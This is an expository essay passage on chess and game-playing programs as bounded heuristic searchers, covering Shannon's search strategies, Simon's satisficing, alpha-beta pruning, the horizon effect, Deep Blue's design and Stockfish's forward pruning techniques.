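# Superhuman game-playing programs as bounded heuristic searchers

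## Chess, search and Simon's idea of bounded rationality

Computer programs play chess and Go far better than any human. Most of them search: they try out possible continuations from the current position, estimate how good the resulting positions are, and choose a move based on those estimates. There are so many continuations that no program examines more than a tiny fraction of them, and the estimates are sometimes wrong. These programs therefore rely on heuristics, rules that usually save work or improve a choice but aren't guaranteed to be right.

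Superhuman game-playing programs are a good test of bounded rationality, an idea from outside computing. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American social scientist who won both the Nobel prize in economics and computing's Turing Award, spent much of his career on this account of how agents choose when their information and computing power fall far short of what full optimisation would need. Simon thought that people, firms and machines cope by choosing well what to examine, and he often used chess to show how.

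### The game tree

Each legal move in a chess position leads to a new position, where the opponent has legal moves in turn, and so on. The game tree is this branching structure of all legal continuations, and each position in it is a node. Chess players count White's move and Black's reply together as one "move", so programmers call one move by one player a ply and measure search depth in plies.

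The standard way to choose a move from a tree is minimax, which values a position by assuming that each side picks the continuation best for itself. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) worked through a small example in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so nine positions can arise after two plies. Each position has a score, and higher scores favour White. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. The lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. Higher scores among the nine don't affect the choice, because Black would not pick the replies that lead to them. In a deeper tree, the same calculation runs backwards from the last ply, taking the minimum at Black's turns and the maximum at White's.

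Minimax gives perfect play if the tree runs to the end of every game. Chess has no chance or hidden information, and its drawing rules stop a game from going on forever, so every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with best play. Shannon called this an existence theorem. It shows that each position has a true value but gives no practical way to find it.

Some games have a simple rule for perfect play. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a perfect player writes the size of each pile in binary and lines the numbers up as if to add them. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against perfect play; otherwise that player can win. Perfect play in Nim therefore takes very little computation. Nobody has found such a rule for chess, and Shannon doubted that anyone would, because the game's rules are so arbitrary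 and complicated.

### Counting positions and counting games

The remaining option is to search the game tree. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for a White move and a Black reply, and about 10¹²⁰ lines of play over a 40-move game. He wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own numbers give about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. Alpha-beta pruning greatly reduces the work by skipping branches that provably cannot change the minimax result, but there are still far too many lines to search.

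Chess has far fewer possible positions than possible games. A position here means the arrangement of the pieces plus whose turn it is, which castling rights remain and whether an en passant capture is available. Shannon put the total at roughly 10⁴³ by counting the ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares. Gourion (2021) points out in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion* that this formula omits positions with captured pieces or promoted pawns, but includes many arrangements that no legal game can reach. The computer scientist John Tromp gives a better modern estimate of about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ in *John's Chess Playground*. By Gourion's account, Tromp first established an upper bound of 8.73 × 10⁴⁵, then generated a million random positions and checked how many were legal. These figures imply that about one in eighteen was.

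There are more possible chess games than positions because a game is a sequence of positions, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with each ply. Two games that bring out the same pieces in a different order can reach the same position but still count as separate games. Shannon's figure of 10¹²⁰ covers only games of ordinary length. The longest game the current rules permit lasts 8,848 and a half moves. In *The longest possible chess game*, François Labelle gives a range for the number of all permitted games, from 10²⁹²⁴¹, based on a simulation, to 10³⁴⁰⁸², based on a calculation.

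The number of possible chess games is easily confused with the number of possible positions. In their 1992 handbook chapter on chess, Simon and the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer gave the number of games as about 10⁴⁴, which is the figure for positions. In Popular Science's *FYI* (2010), Schaeffer described the number of games as too huge for anyone to bother calculating exactly. The 1992 error doesn't weaken their argument. A computer with unlimited memory could store each position's value and reuse it whenever different moves led to the same position, so 10⁴⁴ is arguably the fairer measure of the task. But at a billion billion positions a second, going through them all would still take about a billion times the present age of the universe.

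### Guessing the value of a position

A program that cannot search to the end of the game has to stop somewhere and guess. An evaluation function is the formula, or in later programs the neural network, that makes the guess: it estimates how good a position is without playing it out. Shannon offered an illustration in which each side collects points, and the value of a position P is the difference:

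f(P) = White's points − Black's points

A side gets 200 points for its king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight and 1 for a pawn. The king's value is so high that losing it is worse than losing everything else combined. A side also loses 0.5 for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and gains 0.1 for each legal move it has. A full version would need many more terms. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a knight, but also one more doubled pawn and five fewer legal moves. The formula gives 5 − 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +1, a slight edge for White.

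Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as his own rough estimates, and said that chess principles have only "a kind of statistical validity", so a counterexample probably exists for any of them. The formula fails badly in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, f(P) shows White a queen ahead. Shannon proposed applying the function only in quiet positions and leaving captures and threats to the search.

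With an evaluation function, minimax works as before on the part of the tree the program has examined. It picks the best move according to the guesses at the edge of that part. Whether this is the best move in chess depends on how good the guesses are and whether the program examined the right positions.

### All moves or selected moves

Shannon was most concerned with where the program should look. His type A strategy searches every legal move to a fixed depth. It is simple, but he thought it would play badly. Three moves by each side produce about a billion positions, so a machine evaluating one position per microsecond (very optimistic in 1950) would need more than 16 minutes for each move. It would see only six plies ahead, and it would stop there even if a player were in check.

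A type B strategy searches only selected moves and follows them further. Shannon sketched two extra functions for this. One tests whether a position is quiet enough to evaluate. The program searches until it reaches such a position, but always at least two moves deep and never more than about ten. The other function scores each move to decide whether to explore it. Checks, captures and attacks score high, defensive moves score in the middle, and most others score low. The score required rises with depth, so the program explores fewer moves from each position as it searches deeper.

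Shannon's evidence that this could succeed came from chess masters. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked them to think aloud over unfamiliar positions. In the example Shannon reproduced, the master considered 44 positions across 16 variations, the longest of which was four and a half moves deep.

A type B program can discard a winning move because it looks bad. Leaving a piece where the opponent can take it is usually a blunder, but sometimes it wins because taking the piece would leave the opponent worse off. Shannon warned that the preliminary screening must not throw such moves away, but it is hard to write a quick test that never does. Type A never misses a move within its depth, but as a result it spends nearly all its time on bad moves.

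According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, the selective type B approach was more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and more efficient algorithms made type A programs stronger. Programs today are closer to type A but use some of the selectivity of type B. Shannon had half expected a mixture. He saw no reason to model the machine on human players and thought it should rely more on raw calculation than people do, but he added that "a little selection goes a long way" because the number of possible variations grows a thousandfold with each move.

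### Simon against economic man

Simon had run into the same difficulty in economics. The "economic man" of traditional theory knows the relevant facts about his situation, has stable and orderly preferences, and can calculate which available action best satisfies them. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wanted to replace him with a chooser who has the information and computing power of a real organism.

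Simon began with the demands of the classical theory, which requires the chooser to attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all outcomes consistently, and know what each action will lead to, or at least the probabilities. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in any situation of real complexity. He allowed that the unconscious might perform them better than the conscious mind, but saw no reason to assume so.

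In Simon's alternative, outcomes need only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The chooser looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, then for an action whose possible outcomes are all in that set. Simon thought chess players do something like this. At move 20, White has in mind some clearly winning positions that might arise by move 30, and tentatively picks a move that leads to one of them if Black cooperates. White then checks Black's other replies. If one of them avoids these positions, White drops the move and tries another. This way, a player can choose a good move without having to establish which move is best.

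Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game positions and reported the result in a footnote. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal variations (30 choices at each of sixteen plies gives nearly the same number), and he had to examine fewer than 100. The ratio is striking, but it rests on two positions and a rough estimate by the man whose theory was at stake. The footnote also reports only the saving in work, with no check on whether the moves he found were the strongest available. As Simon pointed out, the saving depends on a player being able to recognise a fair share of won positions as won. The method would fail in a game where winning positions looked like any others.

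An economist could object that someone selling a house may call anything above $15,000 satisfactory, but would surely still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon answered that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to take or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller needs an acceptance price. The economist could then ask why the seller shouldn't calculate the best acceptance price, and so optimise after all.

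Simon did the calculation in an appendix. The optimal acceptance price on any day is the price the seller can expect to get by not selling that day and choosing optimally afterward. Suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the house has to sell by the third day. On day three the seller takes whatever comes, which averages $15,000, so on day two the seller should refuse anything below $15,000. Half the time the day-two offer is above that, averaging $17,500, and half the time the seller waits and gets $15,000 on average. The average sale price from day two onward is therefore $16,250, which is the right acceptance price for day one.

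The best threshold is easy to calculate given the probabilities of all future offers, but Simon's point was that setting the threshold optimally takes far more information than using it does. His ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers that come in. More generally, the chooser's standard, which Simon called the aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. He accepted that if the costs of searching were known, one could work out how long it is best to keep searching. But he thought that choosers generally do not know these costs, and that turning his theory back into optimisation therefore assumes away the limits it was meant to describe.

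### The first move that is good enough

Simon later called this way of choosing satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard, then taking it without establishing that it is the best. In 1958 he, the computer scientist Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw described a chess program that worked this way. It fixed a value in advance, analysed candidate moves one after another, and played the first to reach that value. An ordinary minimax program would have compared all the candidates and played the one with the highest value.

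A satisficing program depends heavily on the order in which it considers candidate moves, since it stops at the first acceptable move and never examines a better one further down the list. It also depends on the threshold the programmer sets. A low threshold lets through mediocre moves, while a very high one makes the program search the whole list and saves no work. Satisficing only determines when to stop, so the program still needs some look-ahead and some evaluation to put a value on each candidate.

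In one kind of position the rule costs nothing at all. Simon had observed in 1955 that a player who finds a forced checkmate normally plays it without wondering whether another move also forces mate. The player is right to, because chess has only three results and every winning move is as good as every other. If a program knew the true values, the first winning move it met would also be an optimal one. Stopping early becomes a gamble only because the program has estimates instead, and a move that scores +1 may be a win or may be a draw. (Whether modern engines count as satisficers is a further question, since most of them do compare moves and take the top one.)

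### Choosing what to do next

By 1976 Newell and Simon had turned these experiences into a general claim about intelligence, the heuristic search hypothesis. They held that stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. An intelligent system solves the problem by generating candidates and modifying them step by step until one passes the test. Real systems have much less processing power than their problems could use, so they must avoid generating most candidates. Newell and Simon concluded that intelligence under such limits lies in choosing wisely what to do next.

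The amount of searching is a poor measure of intelligence. Someone who knows algebra can solve AX + B = CX + D in a few steps without a wrong turn, while someone who can only plug in numbers until one works searches far more and understands less. But if solutions are scattered at random among the candidates, no one can do better than chance. Newell and Simon explained that for intelligence to help, the solutions must follow some pattern, and the system must be able to detect that pattern and use it to decide which candidates to generate.

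Newell and Simon noted that strong grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while programs of the day explored as many as a million and played worse. They took this as evidence that brute force was an unpromising route to good chess. Yet in that same decade, programs that searched every move to a fixed depth, known as type A programs, were overtaking the selective ones. This counts against their forecast more than against their heuristic search hypothesis, since a type A program is also a bounded searcher that stops early and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. But it does suggest that they underrated how much a larger search could make up for poor selection.

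Simon distinguished substantive rationality, which is choosing the objectively best action, from procedural rationality, which is using a good procedure for choosing within one's limits. In their 1992 chapter, he and Schaeffer argued that the only non-trivial theory of chess is a theory of procedural rationality. Shannon had made the same point as a joke forty years earlier. He imagined two players of unlimited intellect who draw for colours and survey the pieces, after which one resigns or they agree to a draw. That is all a substantive theory of chess would contain, and the game has openings, plans, sacrifices and blunders only because nobody can play that way.

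The claim is persuasive about what there is to study in chess, though substantive rationality still has some role. Calling a move a mistake means that it turned a won position into a drawn one, or a drawn one into a lost one, which is a statement about the positions' true values. Simon conceded something close to this in 1955, when he wrote that comparing two decision procedures usually requires a broader standard that covers both.

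### Playing strength and perfect play

The usual measure of playing strength makes no reference to true values. It is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. In the usual formula a player rated D points above an opponent should average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

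points per game. A lead of 200 gives about 0.76, a lead of 400 about 0.91 and a lead of 800 about 0.99. Only differences matter, and no mark on the scale stands for perfect play. A program 800 points above the world champion will beat the champion almost every time. It might be close to perfect, or it might be nearly as far from perfect as the champion is from it. The rating is the same in either case.

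Simon's work raises the question of whether extreme capability in these programs requires anything close to complete optimisation. The question has two parts, and answering one doesn't settle the other. The first is how much of the tree a program has to examine to beat every living player. The second is how often a program that strong still chooses an objectively wrong move, and whether an opponent can find and exploit those errors. A program might examine almost none of the tree and still play the best move nearly every time. It might also be superhuman and still play badly in positions that no human opponent had thought to explore.

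## Deep Blue: alpha-beta search on special hardware

In May 1997 the IBM chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts the machine's speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two. Deep Blue is the best candidate to support the view that brute force is enough for superhuman chess.

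With plain minimax, Deep Blue would have searched less than seven plies ahead, not much better than the type A machine Shannon imagined in 1950. Searching 200 million positions a second, it could cover 36 billion positions at three minutes a move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so minimax has to score 1.8 billion positions to look six plies ahead and 64 billion to look seven. Deep Blue actually searched about 12 plies ahead, and most of the difference comes from alpha-beta pruning.

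### Skipping moves without changing the answer

In a tree the same size as Shannon's example, White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The program examines the moves from top to bottom and the replies from left to right.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | skipped | skipped | at most 1 |
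| C | 4 | 2 | skipped | at most 2 |

Black's best reply to A leads to a score of 3, so White can be sure of getting 3 by playing A. The program then turns to B, where the first reply scores 1. Black can therefore hold White to 1 after B, which is worse for White than A, so the program drops B without scoring the other two replies. The first reply to C scores 4, so C could still be better than A, and the program goes on to the second reply. That reply scores 2, so the program drops C as well. It plays A, having scored six of the nine positions.

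The scores of the skipped replies can't change the choice. If one of the skipped replies to B scored 9, Black would ignore it and play the reply that scores 1. If it scored −20, B would be an even worse move than it already looked. The program can therefore choose without calculating exactly how bad B is.

Alpha-beta search is named after two bounds that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the lowest score Black can already hold White to. The program passes both bounds down the tree and abandons a branch once its value can no longer fall between them. A score found near the top of the tree can therefore cut off a branch many plies below.

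Chess players do much the same thing. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999) explained the method through refutations. If a move lets the opponent take the queen, a player needs to find only that one capture to reject the move. To be certain that the capture is a refutation, however, the player has to consider every possible reply to it, in case one of them makes taking the queen a mistake.

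The number of positions the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines moves. It would have needed only five positions if it had examined the reply scoring 2 first after C, and could have needed all nine if it had started with White's worst move. In a small tree from the computer scientist Tsan-sheng Hsu's lecture *Alpha-Beta Pruning* (2025), one order lets the program skip four nodes and another lets it skip none, but both give the same value at the top.

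### The best case

Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out in 1975 how much alpha-beta can save. If every position has b legal moves, the search is d plies deep, and the program always looks at the best move first, the number of final positions it has to score is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where ⌈d/2⌉ is half of d rounded up and ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d rounded down.

The formula counts the final positions needed for two proofs. To establish that a position is worth exactly 3 to White, the program has to show that White can get at least 3 and that Black can stop White from getting more. The first proof requires one good move at each of White's turns and every reply at each of Black's, which gives b^⌊d/2⌋ final positions. The second requires every move at White's turns and one good reply at each of Black's, which gives b^⌈d/2⌉. The proofs share one final position, reached when both sides play their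 best moves, so the formula subtracts 1 to avoid counting it twice. In the small tree above, b is 3 and d is 2, so the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

With 35 moves per position and eight plies, plain minimax scores about 2.25 × 10¹² positions. In the best case, alpha-beta scores 2 × 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million. At 12 plies, the figures are about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ and 3.7 billion. Without pruning, Deep Blue would have needed more than 500 years for one 12-ply search.

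A program can't order moves perfectly before searching, because it would already have to know the best move, but good guesses come close. *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* describes the ordering in real chess programs as almost perfect, and Hsu's figures for Deep Blue fit this. He wrote that the number of positions grew about a thousandfold with every four plies, which means an effective branching factor (the growth in nodes searched per extra ply) of about 5.6. This is slightly below the 5.9, the square root of 35, that perfect ordering would give with 35 moves, presumably because Hsu's thousand is a round number.

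Deep Blue's chips ordered captures by a crude rule. They tried captures of the most valuable piece first and, among those, started with the least valuable capturing piece, so a pawn capturing a queen came before a queen capturing a pawn. This order is often wrong, because the queen may be bait. But a bad guess only slows the search, since alpha-beta still finds the exact minimax answer for the tree it searches. Alpha-beta gets most of its power from ordering heuristics like this one.

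### The horizon effect

That guarantee covers the tree only down to the depth limit, where the scores are estimates. Hans Berliner's *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) described a systematic error that results, which he called the horizon effect. A program can postpone a bad outcome past the point where its search stops, and then evaluate the position as if the outcome had been avoided.

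Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, gave an example in his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) retells it in modern notation. White has a bishop on a4 that Black's pawns are certain to win. A program searching three plies tries the retreat 1.Bb3, finds that 1...c4 traps the bishop, and correctly scores it as lost. It then tries 1.e5, a pawn move that attacks a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to take the pawn with 1...dxe5. White now retreats with 2.Bb3, which uses up the three plies. The program then checks only for captures, so it misses 2...c4, which traps the bishop, and it scores the line as losing only a pawn.

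So the program plays 1.e5 and loses the pawn. On the next turn the bishop is still doomed, and the program delays the loss again, this time by giving up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a large advantage into a hopeless position.

He also described a positive version, in which a program takes an advantage too early. In one of his positions, White can prepare to promote a pawn with two quiet bishop moves, and Black cannot stop the pawn from promoting. A three-ply search doesn't reach that far, but it finds that pushing the pawn at once wins material. The program therefore pushes the pawn, and Black gives up a knight for it. White is still ahead but must now force mate with a bishop and knight, which is much harder.

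Searching a little deeper doesn't remove the problem, since a deeper search has a horizon too. Berliner estimated that a master needs to look at least 14 plies ahead about once a game, when the best programs managed five. He also concluded that the programs of his day could never reach master level with the structure they had. This forecast failed within about ten years, when Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, became the first program rated as a US national master. His diagnosis lasted better, and in 1992 the computer scientist Tony Marsland, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, still called the horizon effect "an unresolved defect of chess programs".

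### Where Deep Blue looked further

Deep Blue had two main defences against the horizon effect, and both made its search selective.

One was quiescence search, a narrow extra search that starts where the regular search stops. The side to move may accept the position or make a capture. The opponent then has the same choice, and so on until one side runs out of captures or prefers to stop. The program uses the score only after that. This follows Shannon's advice to evaluate only quiet positions. Deep Blue also considered some checks and escapes from check, but a search limited to forcing moves can still miss a quiet threat like the one to Berliner's bishop.

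Quiescence search uses a rule of thumb to choose which moves to examine. According to Hsu, an early experiment found that a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that looked four plies deeper. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions by two to four, while four more plies can multiply it by a thousand.

The other defence was to extend the regular search along promising lines. Hsu and his colleagues had developed one such technique, the singular extension, for their earlier machine ChipTest. When one move looks much better than all the alternatives, the program searches it more deeply, because the value of the position depends on that move being sound. The technique needs no chess knowledge, since the program identifies such moves from its search results. During the 1997 match, Deep Blue's regular search reached about 12 plies, while its extensions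 followed forcing lines to about 40.

In the last few plies before the quiescence search, the 1997 chips could also discard moves that looked irrelevant. This technique, called forward pruning, can discard a good move. Later engines rely on it far more heavily.

### The machine

Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. In theory the machine could search about a billion positions a second, but it sustained only about 200 million because it is hard to keep 480 chips busy on one search tree. Hsu thought that more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but his team spent the time on chess knowledge instead.

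A 12-ply search had three stages. One processor searched the first four plies in software, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched those positions four plies further, also in software. Finally, the chips searched the last four plies and ran the quiescence search. The software handled less than 1% of the positions but covered two thirds of the depth, so the team could make that part of the search as selective as it liked without slowing the machine down. Hsu had some evidence that running the full set of extensions on the chips would have made Deep Blue significantly stronger, but he judged it too risky to design in the time he had.

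Each chip also contained the evaluation function, which had a fast part and a slow part. The fast part took one clock cycle and covered the large, easily computed terms, such as where each piece stood and whether a pawn could outrun the enemy king. The slow part took 11 cycles and scored subtler features, including pins, pawn structure, trapped pieces and control of squares. For king safety before castling, the function computed three scores, for castling kingside, castling queenside and staying in the centre, then averaged them with weights that depended on how easy it was to castle.

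The chips skipped the slow evaluation when the fast score was so far outside the range relevant to the search that the slow evaluation was unlikely to change the result. At realistic search depths, only about 15% of positions needed the slow evaluation. Deep Blue was therefore selective both in which moves it followed and in how carefully it evaluated the positions it reached.

### How much of the strength was speed

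Hsu had started out as a believer in speed. One of his original goals for Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, was to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster. In the history he gives, better chess came largely from faster hardware. A 1997 program running at a hundredth of Deep Blue's speed probably could not have beaten Kasparov.

Some of the best evidence that speed was only part of why these machines won comes from the people who built them. When ChipTest won the 1987 North American computer championship, many people credited its speed, but Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) argued that the major factor was its new extension technique. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list the extensions and the complex evaluation function among the reasons for Deep Blue's 1997 win, along with the chip, the parallel hardware and a database of grandmaster games.

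In early 1997 a hardware bug created something close to a controlled test by slowing a single chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial chess program on a PC. Hsu's team played the chip against two of the top commercial programs, and it won all ten games. Since the speeds were roughly equal, the difference must have come mostly from how the chip searched and evaluated positions. Ten games is a small sample, and Hsu warned that the results were a poor measure of real playing strength because the chip kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses in its opponents. But those repeated losses also show how much a poor evaluation function can weaken a program.

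Human players had exploited such weaknesses before. In 1984 the international master David Levy beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0, although Hsu considered the two about equally strong. Kasparov did something similar to an earlier version of Deep Blue in their first match, in 1996. The score was level after four games, but he then identified the machine's weak points and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice". For the rematch, his team put more chess knowledge on the chip. They also made the weight of each positional feature adjustable in case Kasparov found another weakness, and they changed the weights between games.

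Deep Blue combined great speed with exact pruning, selective extensions and a carefully built evaluation function, and this was enough to beat the best human player over six games. Its win does not show that brute force alone is enough, since it searched only a small part of the game tree and relied on estimates of the positions where its search stopped. Its performance in the match corresponds to a rating of about 2875, against Kasparov's 2815, but Hsu did not take that figure too seriously. The 1997 version never played another match, so no one could study it at length to find its remaining weaknesses.

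## Stockfish: how a chess engine skips most of the tree

Most of the engines that followed Deep Blue kept alpha-beta search but discarded moves far more freely. The strongest of them is Stockfish, a free program that runs on ordinary computers. Stockfish grew out of Tord Romstad's engine Glaurung and thousands of contributions from enthusiasts, according to *706.stockfish_r*, SPEC's documentation for a version used as a processor benchmark.

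Stockfish is selective, even though it can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, more than twice Deep Blue's speed. It discards more than 90% of the moves, which lets it report depths of 30 or more within seconds. The Stockfish FAQ estimates that a brute-force engine, examining every move at millions of positions a second, would reach only about 8 to 10 plies.

This is forward pruning. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, it can change the result of the search. Each cut relies on a guess that the branch doesn't matter, and if the guess is wrong, the program can miss the best move.

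### Move ordering

Stockfish searches one ply deep, then starts again and searches two plies deep, then three, and so on until it runs out of time. The early searches take little time, and each one records good moves for the next. In each position the program tries the recorded move first, then promising captures, and then quiet moves (those that capture nothing), which it ranks largely by how well similar moves have done elsewhere in the search.

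The ranking assumes that a move that worked in a shallower search, or in a neighbouring position, will probably work here. *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development*, an anonymous set of notes for developers, reports that a new search agrees with the remembered move about 85% of the time at a depth of one ply and about 69% at 20 plies or more.

A bad move order only slows down pure alpha-beta search, but it can change the result in Stockfish because the program searches moves near the end of the list less deeply or skips them altogether.

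### The null move

Having the move is nearly always an advantage in chess, and null-move pruning exploits this. When the side to move already stands well, the program lets it pass, which the rules forbid, and searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If the score still reaches beta, the program assumes a real move would do at least as well and abandons the branch, because the opponent has a better option earlier in the tree and would never allow this position. *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (2010) states the underlying assumption that doing nothing would never be the best choice, even if it were legal.

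The developers' guide gives the number of plies Stockfish takes off the search after a pass as

R = 4 + d/3 + min((eval − beta)/152, 6)

where d is the remaining depth and eval is the evaluation of the current position, in the program's internal units. With 12 plies left and an evaluation exactly at beta, R is 8, so the program searches 4 plies where it would otherwise have searched 12. If each ply doubles the work, the test costs about 1/256 as much as the search it may replace.

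The assumption fails in zugzwang, where having to move is a disadvantage. With a White king on d6 and pawn on e6 against a Black king on d8, the game is a draw if it is White's turn, because White can't make progress without giving up the pawn or allowing stalemate. If it is Black's turn, the Black king has to give way and the pawn promotes. But if the program tries the null move for Black here, White cannot win, so the program scores the position as at least a draw for Black even though Black is lost.

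Zugzwang is rare when many pieces are on the board, and engines commonly turn off the null move when a side has only its king and pawns. In *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008) proposed a program that, when the pass suggests a cut, continues searching the position at a reduced depth before accepting the result. They report that this method detects most zugzwangs and, on average, builds a smaller tree than the standard method while playing better tactically.

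How well the null move works depends on the game. Zugzwang plays a bigger role in Othello than in chess, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that Othello programs either avoid null moves or use them differently. The null move therefore builds in some knowledge of chess, even though it looks like a general search trick.

### Late move reductions

If the move ordering is good, the best move is usually among the first few. Late move reductions rely on this. The program searches the early moves to full depth and, instead of discarding the later ones, searches them to a smaller depth.

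As a safeguard, the classical method searches a move again at full depth if its reduced search scores above alpha (Chessprogramming Wiki, *Late Move Reductions*). Stockfish varies the depth of the second search according to the result of the first. According to the developers' guide, these reductions succeed 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of node.

The safeguard works only if the shallow search finds a good result. A sacrifice whose benefit comes much later looks like a loss of material, so it may not get its second search. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on a famous example, Plaskett's puzzle. It is an endgame study by the Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen, which the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed to players at a Brussels tournament in 1987. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it.

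White wins the puzzle with a line that gives up a knight on the third move. At a reported depth of 30, Stockfish evaluated White as almost three pawns behind, and the winning first move wasn't among its top five. At depth 39, after 18 minutes, it had found the move and evaluated White as about four pawns ahead. In a corrected version of the puzzle, White can force mate in 30 plies, but Stockfish didn't see the mate until it reached a reported depth of 37. Maharaj and colleagues think the sacrifice probably came near the end of the move list, because the alternatives leave White with more material.

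### Futility pruning

Futility pruning gives up on positions that already look hopeless. If the evaluation is far below what a player can get elsewhere, the program assumes that the few remaining plies can't close the gap, and it stops searching there. The gap has to be larger when more plies remain. In the source code of an older Stockfish version, it is

margin = 168 × (d − i)

where d is again the remaining depth, and i is 1 if the side that is ahead has been improving its position and 0 if it hasn't. With five plies to go, the margin is 672 or 840 internal units.

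This fails when the side that is behind has a strong continuation that the evaluation misses, such as a quiet move that prepares mate. The guide estimates that futility pruning is right about 94–95% of the time, compared with about 99.5% for the null move. As the evaluation function improved, the program could rely on it to skip more positions, and the guide reports that developers raised the depth limit for futility pruning from 8 plies to 9 and then 11.

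Even when a cut is wrong one time in twenty, most of the errors happen deep in the tree, in lines that would not have affected the final choice. Many are also temporary, because the program stops using a pruning technique once the remaining depth exceeds a cap, so it returns to skipped branches as the search deepens. Maharaj and colleagues conclude that with infinite time the engine would converge on the optimal line of play, though in a real game the clock may run out first.

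### The effective branching factor

The effective branching factor measures how much these bets save. If a search to depth D examines N nodes, Stockfish's developers calculate it as

B = N^(1/D)

Stockfish's *Useful data* lists how many nodes each version needs to reach a given depth from the starting position. Stockfish 9 needed 208 million nodes to reach depth 30, a factor of 1.89 per level of depth. Stockfish 17 needed only 6.3 million, a factor of 1.68, and by depth 50 its factor had fallen to 1.49. Small differences in the factor compound with depth, and at depth 49 Stockfish 10 needed 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17. These figures are noisy because they come from a single search per version, but newer versions clearly tend to need fewer nodes.

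Chess engines skipped parts of the tree well before Stockfish. In *Branching Factor of top engines*, a chess programming forum thread, Laskos measured how much the node count grew with each extra ply for several older programs. The table lists these results alongside a figure for Deep Blue derived from Hsu's account.

| Engine | Approximate date | Effective branching factor |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 5.6 |
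| Crafty 8.11 | 1994–95 | 4.1 |
| AnMon 5.10 | about 1999 | 3.0 |
| Shredder 6 | 2002 | 2.5 |
| Stockfish | late 2013 | 1.5 |

A program could get a low factor by discarding moves at random, so a low factor alone doesn't show that a program searches well. Another forum member raised this objection, and Laskos agreed that some engines with lower factors than Stockfish were much weaker. Laskos therefore had AnMon play Komodo 8, a leading engine of 2014, with both searching to depth 8. Komodo won 46 games, lost 36 and drew 18, so the two were about equally strong at that depth. But Komodo searched only about 17,000 nodes to reach it, about 98% fewer than AnMon's 830,000. When both engines had the same amount of time, Komodo searched nearly 17 plies deep to AnMon's 9 and scored 99.5 points out of 100.

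A 30-ply search with a factor of 2 has 2³⁰ nodes, or about 10⁹. Alpha-beta with 35 legal moves and perfect ordering has a factor of √35, about 5.9, which gives 35¹⁵ nodes, or about 10²³. At 500 million positions a second, the first search takes about two seconds and the second takes about nine million years.

However, the alpha-beta search would settle every line to 30 plies, whereas the depth Stockfish reports is only the number of times it has restarted its search with a higher target. Most branches end well before that depth, while some forcing lines go far beyond it. A full search to 9 plies is certain to find any mate in five, but Stockfish can report a much greater depth and still miss one. According to the FAQ, this is an acceptable drawback of such heavy pruning.

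### NNUE

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a handwritten formula, a much more elaborate version of the one Shannon sketched. It now uses an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, a design that Yu Nasu invented in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

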